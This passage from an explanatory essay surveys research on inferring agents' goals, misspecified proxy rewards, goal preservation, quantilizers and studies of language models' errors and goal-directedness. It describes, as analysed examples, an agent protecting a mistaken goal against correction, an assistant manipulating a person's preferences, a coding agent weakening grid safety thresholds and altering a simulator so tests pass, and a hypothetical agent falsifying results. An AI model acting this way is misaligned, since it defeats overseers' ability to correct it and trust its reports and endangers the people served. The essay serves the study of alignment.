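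In one task, an agent wants one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its key on a door that brings it nearer to the blue gem, and then can't open the next door. Suppose a good planner would make this move 1% of the time if it wanted the blue gem and 2% of the time if it wanted the yellow one. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, an observer who assumes good planning will give blue a probability of one in three. Now suppose a planner that stops planning early would make the move 40% of the time if it wanted the blue gem and 2% if it wanted the yellow one. An observer who assumes this kind of planner will give blue a probability of 0.40/0.42, or about 95%.

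When the observer sees each state clearly and actions have certain effects, the probability of goal $g$ is

$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \sum_{p_{1:t}} \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(p_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_{\tau-1}, g)\, P(a_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_\tau),$$

where $p_\tau$ is the plan at step $\tau$. There are far too many plans to add up, so the program keeps a small number of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It extends them as the agent moves and drops those that fit badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with a method that assumes Boltzmann rationality. The table gives how often each method ranked the true goal first three quarters of the way through.

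| Task | Possible goals | Limited-planner model | Boltzmann model | Boltzmann model given the path in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than chance in two of the four tasks, largely because its calculations didn't converge. With its computation focused on the states the agent would visit, it ranked the true goal first more often than the limited-planner model in all four. The accuracy figures therefore show mainly that the new method saves computation.

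Better evidence for the model of planning comes from comparing its probabilities with people's judgements. On ten paths, six of which involved poor or failed plans, its probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people, against 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model's probabilities changed slowly when an agent turned back, because the model could account for the wasted steps as slips.

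The method also worked fairly well on paths from five volunteers, ranking the right goal first 79% of the time with the gems and 73% with the block words. It did worse when the agent's distance estimates were cruder than those in the model, which cut its accuracy with the block words from 87% to 43%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only short lists of goals and assumed each goal was final. Their program could infer that an agent wants a gem, but not that it wants the gem in order to sell it.

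Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate how much computation each agent spends. They treat this as a hidden number $b$, which controls how long a step-by-step planning procedure runs before it returns an action. If $P_b(a \mid s, g)$ is the probability of action $a$ after that much planning for goal $g$, the observer sees

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \sum_b P(b)\, P_b(a \mid s, g)$$

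and estimates the budgets and the goals together. For the villages, $b$ could be the number of years that a village looks ahead.

Jacob and colleagues applied this method to routes, human utterances and chess moves, and it matched or beat Boltzmann models in all three. The estimated budgets also correlated with measures of the players' skill and the difficulty of the task, which suggests that they measure something real. But a chess player's goal is hardly in doubt, so success at chess supports the method's estimates of planning more than its estimates of goals.

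Assigning each person a single planning budget may still be too simple. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a person looks further ahead in some states than in others, and aims to infer this changing depth along with the reward. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents a demonstrator's intention as a program, which can include subgoals and the order of steps, instead of choosing from a short list of goals. It also models limits on how the demonstrator plans both the task and the movements.

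An observer can sometimes tell from the data that an assumption about the planner is wrong. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver that pays attention to only part of the scene. A standard inference method was given the driver's true rewards and could add others, change the amount of random error and adjust the discounting, but even its best fit did not capture the driver's behaviour. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, in which any reward can fit the behaviour only because the observer may also choose any planner.

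An observer doesn't always need a full explanation of an AI system's behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers all the models of the world that an agent might have, given what it has done so far, and examines which actions it could take in a new situation. If none of those actions is dangerous, the observer doesn't need to know which model the agent has.

### Separating goals from beliefs

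The methods so far learn from what an agent does, but a program can also learn from a person's choices between clips of behaviour. If it explains the choices by reward alone, it counts value as reward. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, avoid this by learning reward and value together. Their choice model, which Marklund and colleagues later used, scores a clip by adding the rewards $r$ in it to the value $V$ of the state where it ends. But here $V$ is the future reward the person *believes* will follow, so it may be wrong.

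The two parts can be separated when clips end in the same state, because $V$ then cancels. The pianist's true rewards were 0 for waiting, −1 for rehearsing and 20 for a concert. Suppose one clip shows her waiting and then rehearsing, another shows her rehearsing twice, and both end as she arrives at the concert. The scores are −1 + $V$ and −2 + $V$. A judge will choose the first clip about 73% of the time, and the program will correctly infer that rehearsing is 1 worse than waiting, whereas the method that left out $V$ gave an estimate of 18.6 better.

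Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences about the whole future. The second is that she prefers a clip exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it, and that she imagines every future by the same rules. Some pair of $r$ and $V$ then accounts for all her choices between clips, and in any such pair, $r$ expresses her preferences about the whole future. False beliefs distort $V$, but they shift $r$ only by the same constant in every state.

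The method was tested on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she put a high value on the other corners. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the range of rewards, even though the clips were only three states long. In that test, the two clips in each comparison ended in different places. Pairs that shared an ending made learning faster, especially when differences in $V$ were large.

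The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, but Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when people choose differently. The method still works if people attend only to the rewards in a clip, since $V$ can be zero everywhere. It fails if they compare each action with the best one they think is available and are wrong about how the world works. That case may be common, because people who train agents tend to give feedback based on such comparisons.

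Simplicity could not rule out a person who skilfully chooses the opposite of what she wants. Marklund and Van Roy had to exclude this case by assuming that a person picks the clip she prefers more often than not, which seems safe for most people.

### Do people have settled goals to find?

The methods of Evans, Zhi-Xuan, Jacob and their colleagues, and of Marklund and Van Roy, are designed to infer goals that exist before anyone asks about them. But there is evidence that people's goals are less definite. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the order of the questions changed how people described their values. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Benthall and Lujan mention that people may not have rational preferences at all. If so, Marklund and Van Roy's first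 axiom is false, and their theorem doesn't apply.

Someone who believes in settled goals can reply that a limited planner with a settled goal would also give unsteady answers. Suppose a woman is asked whether she would rather have a larger flat or more holidays. She can't imagine every year of each life, so she judges by a few scenes. She will think of different scenes if she has just been asked about her noisy neighbours than if she has just been asked about her tiring job, and her answer may change even though what she wants from life has not. Unsteady answers therefore fit a settled goal with an unreliable planner as well as they fit an unsettled goal. The puzzle about gambles can also be read both ways, since a person who changes her mind after an argument may have discovered a mistake or acquired a new preference.

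One can test this in a small way. If the woman's answers agree more when she has more time, better information and a reminder of what she has overlooked, poor planning probably caused some of the disagreement. If they don't, or if they depend on who gives the reminder, it is harder to believe that she had a settled preference all along.

Goals can also change over time, even if they are definite at any one moment. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper, suggests judging a person by her original preferences if she has given in to temptation, but by her new ones if she has fallen ill or become a parent. That seems right in both cases, but applying it requires first deciding what counts as temptation. *Network Preference Dynamics using Lattice Theory* (2023) proposes that a person's true preferences may be the stable ones, which no longer change as she gathers information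 and talks to others. But stability may not single out one set of preferences, since the pianist may have had a stable love of concerts before she came to enjoy rehearsing and a stable love of rehearsing afterwards.

An assistant can't safely leave the question open and average over the answers, because it may be able to change the person's goals itself. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could happen. Suppose an assistant can leave someone alone, which is worth 10 by her present goals. It can also manipulate her into wanting something very easy to provide. That is worth 5 by her present goals and 1,000 by the new ones. If the assistant is 99% sure that only her present goals count, manipulating her has an expected worth of

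$$0.99 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 14.95,$$

so it will manipulate her, although it is almost certain that this makes her worse off.

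## Does greater capability remove the misalignment or make it worse?

A less capable assistant with the same goals would leave the woman alone, because it wouldn't know how to change what she wants and so couldn't collect the 1,000. Greater capability does more harm in this case, but it helped the chess program, which stopped throwing away its pawn once it searched one half-move further.

The chess program judged positions three half-moves ahead as a shortcut to winning, and a deeper search brought its choices closer to that goal. But the 1,000 is part of what the assistant is trying to maximise, not a shortcut to something else, so better planning gets the assistant more of the 1,000.

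If an agent uses a shortcut to serve a terminal goal, more computation lets it see where the shortcut goes wrong and drop it. But if the shortcut has become the goal, the agent uses the extra computation to pursue the shortcut more effectively. Sorg's short-lived agent, for example, did best with a reward that penalised eating fish. If the same agent lived ten times as long, it would have plenty of time to learn to fish, but the penalty would still discourage it from doing so.

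### Giving the bird its sight

The case of the bird that couldn't see its worms is less clear. Its best reward gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147. Sorg and colleagues did not test what the bird would do if it kept this reward but could see every worm and plan perfectly, so what follows is an inference from their weights and the layout of their grid.

A bird that wanted only worms would walk straight to each one. Each trip takes five or six moves plus one step to eat, so the bird would average about 0.158 worms per step. But the grid has 45 combinations of square and action, and these direct trips use only 19. If novelty still depends on how long ago the bird last used each combination, a bird that repeats the same 19 earns at most 0.937 per step for novelty. Eating adds 0.023, for a total of at most 0.960. A bird that works through all 45, which means walking into walls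 and pecking at bare ground, earns more, 0.967, from novelty alone.

So the bird with the novelty reward won't go straight for the food. By a rough calculation, its best compromise would get it about 0.09 worms per step, up from 0.0745 before it could see, so sight helps its designer a little. But it would eat a smaller share of the worms it could find, about 55% with sight compared with about 65% without.

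The pianist who collected values as payoffs did much worse with more foresight, since one extra week was enough to end her concerts.

### Would the agent correct its goal?

A bird this capable might work out that its taste for novelty is left over from when it couldn't see. Suppose it also finds a button that would make eating its only reward. If it presses the button, it will go straight for worms from then on, which is worth at most 0.960 per step by its present reward. If it doesn't, it can get at least 0.967 by that same reward. So it leaves the button alone, even though it understands why it has the wrong goal.

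Omohundro predicted that agents would tend to preserve their goals, a tendency Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom adds that this applies only to final goals, and that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more. The agent will therefore correct a mistaken subgoal as it plans, but it has a reason to protect a final goal even if that goal is mistaken.

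One of the exceptions Bostrom lists comes from limited computation. If part of a goal takes a lot of memory or processing and will rarely make a difference, the agent has a reason to delete it. Suppose a budgeting program has a rule about bank failures that takes up memory worth 1. The program estimates a one in a thousand chance of needing the rule, in which case the rule would be worth 500. On average the rule is worth 0.5, less than the memory it takes up, so the program deletes it. An agent is most likely to delete the parts of its goal that deal with rare emergencies, although it will keep them if enough depends on them.

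People also change their goals knowingly. In another of Bostrom's examples, someone who doesn't care much for children may decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which involves that change.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation relies on means-rationality. But they argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

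Suppose a woman wants to write to her old teacher on Friday. She knows that she will stop caring about the letter overnight unless she sets a reminder on Thursday. She doesn't set one, and on Friday she doesn't write. It is hard to find a moment when she has the goal and fails to do what it requires, because on Thursday it is not yet time to write, and by Friday she no longer has the goal.

The obvious moment to call her irrational is Thursday, when she still wanted the letter written but chose to give up the goal she needed to keep in order to write it. If she had thrown away her only stamp that day instead, we would call her irrational without waiting to see what happened on Friday. A defender of the timing argument can answer that losing the stamp would make her fail at something she still wanted, whereas losing the goal leaves nobody with an unmet goal. But this judges Thursday's decision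 by what she will want on Friday. The objection to the timing argument seems right if wanting the letter means wanting it to exist, and not just wanting to avoid the feeling of having failed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a "wide-scope" reading of the requirement, which gives the timing argument some support. On this reading, instrumental rationality only requires an agent's ends, beliefs and intentions to fit together. A man who wants to stop smoking and believes that he must throw away his cigarettes to do so can comply by throwing them away, giving up the aim, or dropping the belief. The supplement also reports the objection that dropping the belief seems less rational than the other two.

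Part of the disagreement is about what having a goal involves. Let $g_0(s_t)$ be how good the state at step $t$ is by the goal the agent has now, and let $g_t(s_t)$ be how good it is by whatever goal the agent has at that step. An agent could choose its plan to maximise either

$$\sum_t g_0(s_t) \quad \text{or} \quad \sum_t g_t(s_t).$$

The first agent protects its goal, apart from exceptions like Bostrom's. The second would gladly swap its goal for one that is easier to satisfy, such as staying where it is. Neither has any reason to adopt its designer's objective in particular. So even if Southan and colleagues are right, they show only that a bird could give up novelty without being irrational, and it would need another reason to pursue worms instead.

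In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what agents would tend to choose if their desires were picked at random, and found a bias towards preserving those desires. This is compatible with the timing argument, because an agent can be biased towards preserving its desires without being rationally required to. The bias matters more to a designer than the requirement does, because she needs to know what the agent will probably do.

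### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

An agent that won't correct its goal can end in disaster if it is capable enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which almost any objective leads to this outcome.

In the model, a designer has a true reward $r^*$, which gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. She can't express it exactly, so she gives the agent a proxy reward $\hat{r}$. She chooses the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and never changes it. The agent then learns everything about the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. The model excludes objectives that judge the agent's actions directly, for instance by how closely they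 resemble a person's.

Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. The first is an *uninformed policy*, which uses no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. $V_0$ is the expected true reward of the best uninformed policy, and one can think of it as how good things are before anyone deploys an AI.

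The second baseline is an *uninformed reward*. The agent knows the environment perfectly and plans perfectly, but it pursues an objective with no connection to what the designer wants, such as the output of a different untrained network. It will rearrange the world to suit that objective, and the result may look nothing like the world people live in. Let $\overline{V}$ be the expected true reward under the best such objective and $\overline{\sigma}$ its standard deviation. Marklund and colleagues consider cases where both are close to zero and $V_0$ is far above them.

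They call the agent's performance catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which can lie anywhere from $\overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2$ up to $V_0$. The word fits when the threshold is low, but if the threshold is just below $V_0$, even an agent that does slightly more harm than good counts as catastrophic.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the company's results stay the same. If it acts at random, it is unlikely to cause serious trouble, because even writing a change that the engineers will accept takes skill. Suppose instead that it maximises a proxy based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters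 the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of an enormous blackout.

Whether random behaviour is harmless depends on the surroundings, though. If the agent controlled the grid's switches directly, with no engineers in between, random actions could black out a city.

### How much would the designer have to say?

The theorem concerns the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward, $I(r^*; \hat{r})$. If the agent's performance reaches the threshold, then

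$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2\big), \qquad d(v \,\|\, w) = v \log_2 \frac{v}{w} + (1-v) \log_2 \frac{1-v}{1-w}.$$

The number $p$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, where an outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. The factor $d$ grows as good outcomes get rarer. The theorem also assumes that how good one outcome is gives no information about how good any other is, and that an outcome's attainability is unrelated to how good it is.

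A simple case shows why attainability matters. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, with a true reward of 1, and all the others have a reward of 0. The agent can bring about only one outcome in a million, and the designer doesn't know which ones when she writes the proxy. If she puts 1,000 safe outcomes at the top of her ranking, there is only about a 0.1% chance that the agent can reach any of them. Otherwise it takes the highest-ranked outcome it can reach, which she never judged and which has a 99% chance of being bad. If she lists a million safe outcomes, the chance that the agent can reach at least one rises to 63%. She therefore has to rank a great many safe outcomes, most of which the agent can't reach.

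For a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives $d(0.5 \,\|\, 0.01) \approx 2.33$ bits (in this simple case the bound holds without the $\overline{\sigma}/2$). Multiplying this by a million gives 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. A phone photo is usually larger, so this designer has no serious problem.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, making the total prohibitive. But the formula counts only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. Picking one out would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ were safe. That isn't absurd, since working software is about that rare among terabytes of random characters. But the theorem doesn't establish whether tolerable outcomes are anywhere near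 that rare among those a powerful agent might aim for.

People also generalise, so a designer who rules out one blackout means to rule out all of them. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version of their result, in which outcomes fall into groups and all outcomes in a group are equally good. The bound then depends on how attainable the groups are. They argue that this changes little, assuming that the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none.

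The bound depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others. The agent can then reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to less than four. But it is hard for the designer to find groups whose members really are equally good. For example, all outcomes with few outages may seem equally good, but the agent could reach one of them by loosening the safety thresholds.

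The assumption that attainable outcomes are unrelated to good ones is also doubtful. People's wants developed in the world they live in, and many of the outcomes they value resemble the current state of that world, which is evidently attainable. Marklund and colleagues themselves suggest that an agent might learn from its environment what its designer wants, which would be impossible if the environment contained no information about those wants.

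The assumption that the proxy stays fixed is the easiest one for a designer to change. She can watch the agent and correct the proxy, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually patch a fault once they know about it, and the paper recommends studying proxies that keep learning. Continued correction mostly worked in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, but those agents couldn't interfere with the judges. An agent that wants to keep its current objective, as the bird did, has a reason to prevent correction. An agent can also do something irreversible before anyone notices the fault.

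No real agent knows its environment completely or finds the best policy every time. Marklund and colleagues note that designers usually stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns and isn't explicitly maximising anything. They leave open when such systems are safe. The theorem describes agents at the limit of capability, and it doesn't establish how capable an agent must be before problems begin.

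### The right amount of pressure

The paper's last theorem is about agents in the middle of the scale. Such an agent starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and incurs a penalty for any departure from it. The formula is the same as for an agent that has to make an effort to think before departing from its default, with expected proxy reward in place of utility and the optimisation pressure $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Here a designer imposes the penalty on purpose. An agent that finds thinking difficult gets the same protection without anyone intending it, and loses that protection as thinking becomes easier.

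Suppose the default is a mixture of 1,000 equally likely policies. Of these, 899 are ordinary, with a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.5. Another 100 are improvements, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.9. The last one is a loophole, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0.

| Pressure $\lambda$ | Chance of an improvement | Chance of the loophole | Average true reward |
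|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 44% | 3% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 61% | 12% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 39% | 58% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.004 |

At first, more pressure helps, because there are many more improvements than loopholes. Beyond some point, the loopholes' higher scores outweigh their rarity, and the agent does far worse than the default.

Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They prove that if some of the default policies may turn out better than others, some proxy and some level of pressure will give a result better than $V_0$, however few bits the designer can supply. Since the threshold for catastrophe is never above $V_0$, the same limit that makes the agent useful also averts catastrophe. But the theorem doesn't help the designer find that proxy and level, and the improvement over $V_0$ may be tiny.

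### Picking at random from the top

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to limit optimisation. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, describes the problem that led to it. A system whose only objective is to make money on the stock market gives no weight to whether it causes a crash in the process.

A quantilizer starts from a base policy that its designer considers reasonably safe, such as imitating what people do. It ranks the base policy's actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as the base policy. It follows the base policy when $q = 1$ and turns into a maximiser as $q$ approaches 0.

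A quantilizer therefore takes no action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base policy does. Let $p_0(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base policy, $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer, and $c(a)$ any cost that is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\, c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a p_0(a)\, c(a).$$

With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base policy. If the base policy causes a crash once in a million trades, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. The designer doesn't have to know which trades cause crashes, or even that crashes are the danger, because this bound holds for every cost.

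Among the 1,000 policies in the table, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ keeps the loophole and 99 improvements, so its average true reward is 0.891. With $q = 0.01$, it keeps the loophole and nine improvements, which lowers the average to 0.81, and it takes the loophole 10% of the time, 100 times as often as the default. With $q = 0.001$, it keeps only the loophole.

Satisficing sounds similar but gives no such guarantee. Suppose an agent will accept any policy with a proxy reward of at least 1. All 100 improvements and the loophole qualify, and the rule doesn't determine which the agent takes. If it searches for the highest-scoring policy, which is one way to be sure of passing the test, it will take the loophole every time. Simon's house seller is safer because he considers offers in the order they arrive. An agent that drew policies at random from the default and took the first acceptable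 one would effectively be a quantilizer, and would take the loophole only once in 101 times.

The guarantee also limits good results. If only one in a million of the base policy's plans would cure a disease, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will choose such a plan with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. People hope that very capable systems will do things nobody now knows how to do, but a quantilizer that imitates people is unlikely to do most of them.

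The bound weakens with repeated choices. If an agent makes three decisions and picks from the top 1% each time, it may follow some sequences a million times as often as the base policy would. To keep the overall factor at 100 over ten decisions, it would have to set $q$ at about 0.63, picking from the top 63% each time, which hardly improves on the default. It could rank whole plans instead, but then it would have to evaluate far more of them.

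### Why a limit may need resetting

A limit that works well for one agent may not suit a more capable one. Suppose the agent gets better at searching and finds a loophole with a proxy reward of 3 in place of the old one. With $\lambda = 3$, which gave the best result in the table, the chance of taking the loophole rises from 12% to 74%, and the average true reward falls from 0.68 to about 0.2. The quantilizer is unaffected, because it depends only on the order of the policies and the loophole was already first.

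The quantilizer's weak point is its base policy. A more capable system may have a more dangerous base policy, for example because its designer uses an earlier version of the system as the base. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 policies are now loopholes, 100 are improvements and 850 are ordinary. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ keeps 50 loopholes and 50 improvements and averages 0.45, which is worse than the 0.515 from following the base policy. With $q = 0.15$ it keeps all 100 improvements and averages 0.6. But the designer can work out that 0.15 is better only if she knows how many policies are loopholes, and if she could recognise the loopholes she would remove them.

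## What do today's AI systems show?

In the last example, the true reward of each of the 1,000 policies was known, so the loopholes were easy to identify. A researcher studying a real AI system sees only its behavior. If a coding assistant breaks a customer's website, it may have tried to repair the site and failed, or it may have succeeded at something else, such as passing the automated tests. A more capable assistant would be less likely to fail at the repair, but it would also be better at passing the tests without repairing the site.

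Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, which learn to continue text and then get further training to follow instructions and complete tasks.

### Consistent errors and random ones

A simple way to look for the difference is to give a system the same task many times. A system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while the mistakes of an unreliable one should vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to split a model's error into two parts:

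$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

They calculate this share in more than one way. With the Brier score, each answer becomes a list of numbers, such as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and the error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct list. Suppose a question has four options and A is correct:

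| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A nine times in ten, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which can write out their reasoning before answering. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs, and questions about how the model would behave in situations that matter for safety. The models attempted each task at least 30 times.

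On every kind of task, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so this might only show that models guess when a question is hard. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

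Critics of the paper have offered another explanation. On some questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for any of them. Answers would then vary more after longer reasoning, no matter who was answering. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger budget for reasoning, they became more accurate, and all except Sonnet 4 also became slightly more consistent in their errors. Long reasoning may therefore often be a sign that a model is lost, rather than the cause of its erratic answers.

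The effect of size was less regular. Among the Qwen3 models in these tests, which had up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. As the models grew, the share of error from variance fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. This share can rise even when both kinds of error shrink. For example, if bias² falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.4 to 0.2, total error falls from 0.8 to 0.3, but the share from variance rises from 50% to 67%.

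Averaging several answers to the same question reduces the random part of the error. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. For the last row of the table, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02, making it equal to the bias part. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as deleting a database.

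### Does bias mean a wrong goal?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Bias doesn't have to mean that a system has the wrong goal, though this reading treats it that way. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then ran each network for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger, and they infer that a network learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably. But a small network that regularly ends up in the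 wrong place does so because it lacks the skill to reach the bottom, not because it is aiming for that place, so its bias also comes from pursuing the right goal badly.

Variance can also hide a wrong goal. In the last row of the table, the model gives the same wrong answer once in ten attempts, and 90% of its error counts as incoherent. Suppose an agent does its job honestly in nine runs out of ten and carefully falsifies the results in the tenth, always in the same way. Its error would also count as mostly incoherent, though anyone who read the tenth run would see competent fraud. The incoherent share of error also doesn't measure how often things go wrong. An agent with a high share and very few errors may be safer than one with a low share and many errors.

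Hägele and colleagues support their theory with an earlier survey, in which eleven people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked them by intelligence and six by coherence, and those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence, because the coherence raters had to judge, among other things, how well a single fixed utility function would explain each one's behaviour, and something that skilfully pursues many aims would do badly on that question.

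Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit on their results. Their tasks had definite right answers, and they believe that none of the training objectives was meaningfully wrong for those tasks. When a model is trained on the wrong objective, they expect the error from that objective to dominate as models improve, because greater capability reduces the other errors. They therefore recommend more work on badly chosen rewards. Their results are consistent with models pursuing the right goal badly, in settings where a proxy reward was unlikely to misdirect them.

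Long tasks may also change an agent's goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues study *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. They warn that drift is hard to detect because the goal can shift gradually and change the agent's behaviour only slightly. Comparing only the ends of many runs wouldn't show that drift had occurred. Drift would add to the agent's bias if it went in the same direction every time, and to its variance if the direction differed between runs.

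### Models that could try harder

A model can also have the right goal and the necessary skill but not use all of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. If $R$ is the agent's average result, $R_0$ the average from acting at random, and $R_c$ the average it would get by making full use of its abilities, then

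$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}.$$

In one task, a model is given up to five simulated blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It doesn't know their heights, but it can measure each block as often as it likes. A single measurement has a typical error of 10%, so an 8 cm block often appears to be 7.2 or 8.8 cm tall. Averaging 16 measurements of that block reduces the typical error to 0.2 cm.

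To estimate $R_c$, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to measure a block. They then simulated an agent that made measurement errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks it thought were tallest. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated agent's towers average 17 cm and the real model's towers average 16 cm, the model's goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

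Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, although no block was that tall.

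The experiment doesn't show whether the models pursued the goal of building the tower half-heartedly or traded it off against another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught the models to keep their output short and finish promptly. A model like that would measure each block only once to save time, and it might be doing well by its own standards. The task didn't penalize extra measurements, so saving time this way didn't help the experimenter.

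Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still performed well below what its measuring ability allowed, so a discouraging or neutral prompt can't fully explain the shortfall.

Taking many measurements isn't clear evidence of determination either. Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same action, because language models tend to continue repetitive text. Someone who only counted measurements would mistake this for persistence.

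The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. However, all the tasks used blocks, and none of the eight models is among today's leading ones. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out models that reason at length before acting, because these often made up the results of their actions.

### Training on the wrong reward

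Older experiments show more clearly how an agent can pursue a wrong goal well. In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues described *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. One agent learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the right end, jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before. In the same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured *reward over-optimisation*. They trained language models to score well on a learned reward and checked the results against another model that stood in for human judgement. The learned reward kept rising, while the second model's score rose and then fell, which is the pattern in Goldilocks' Law.

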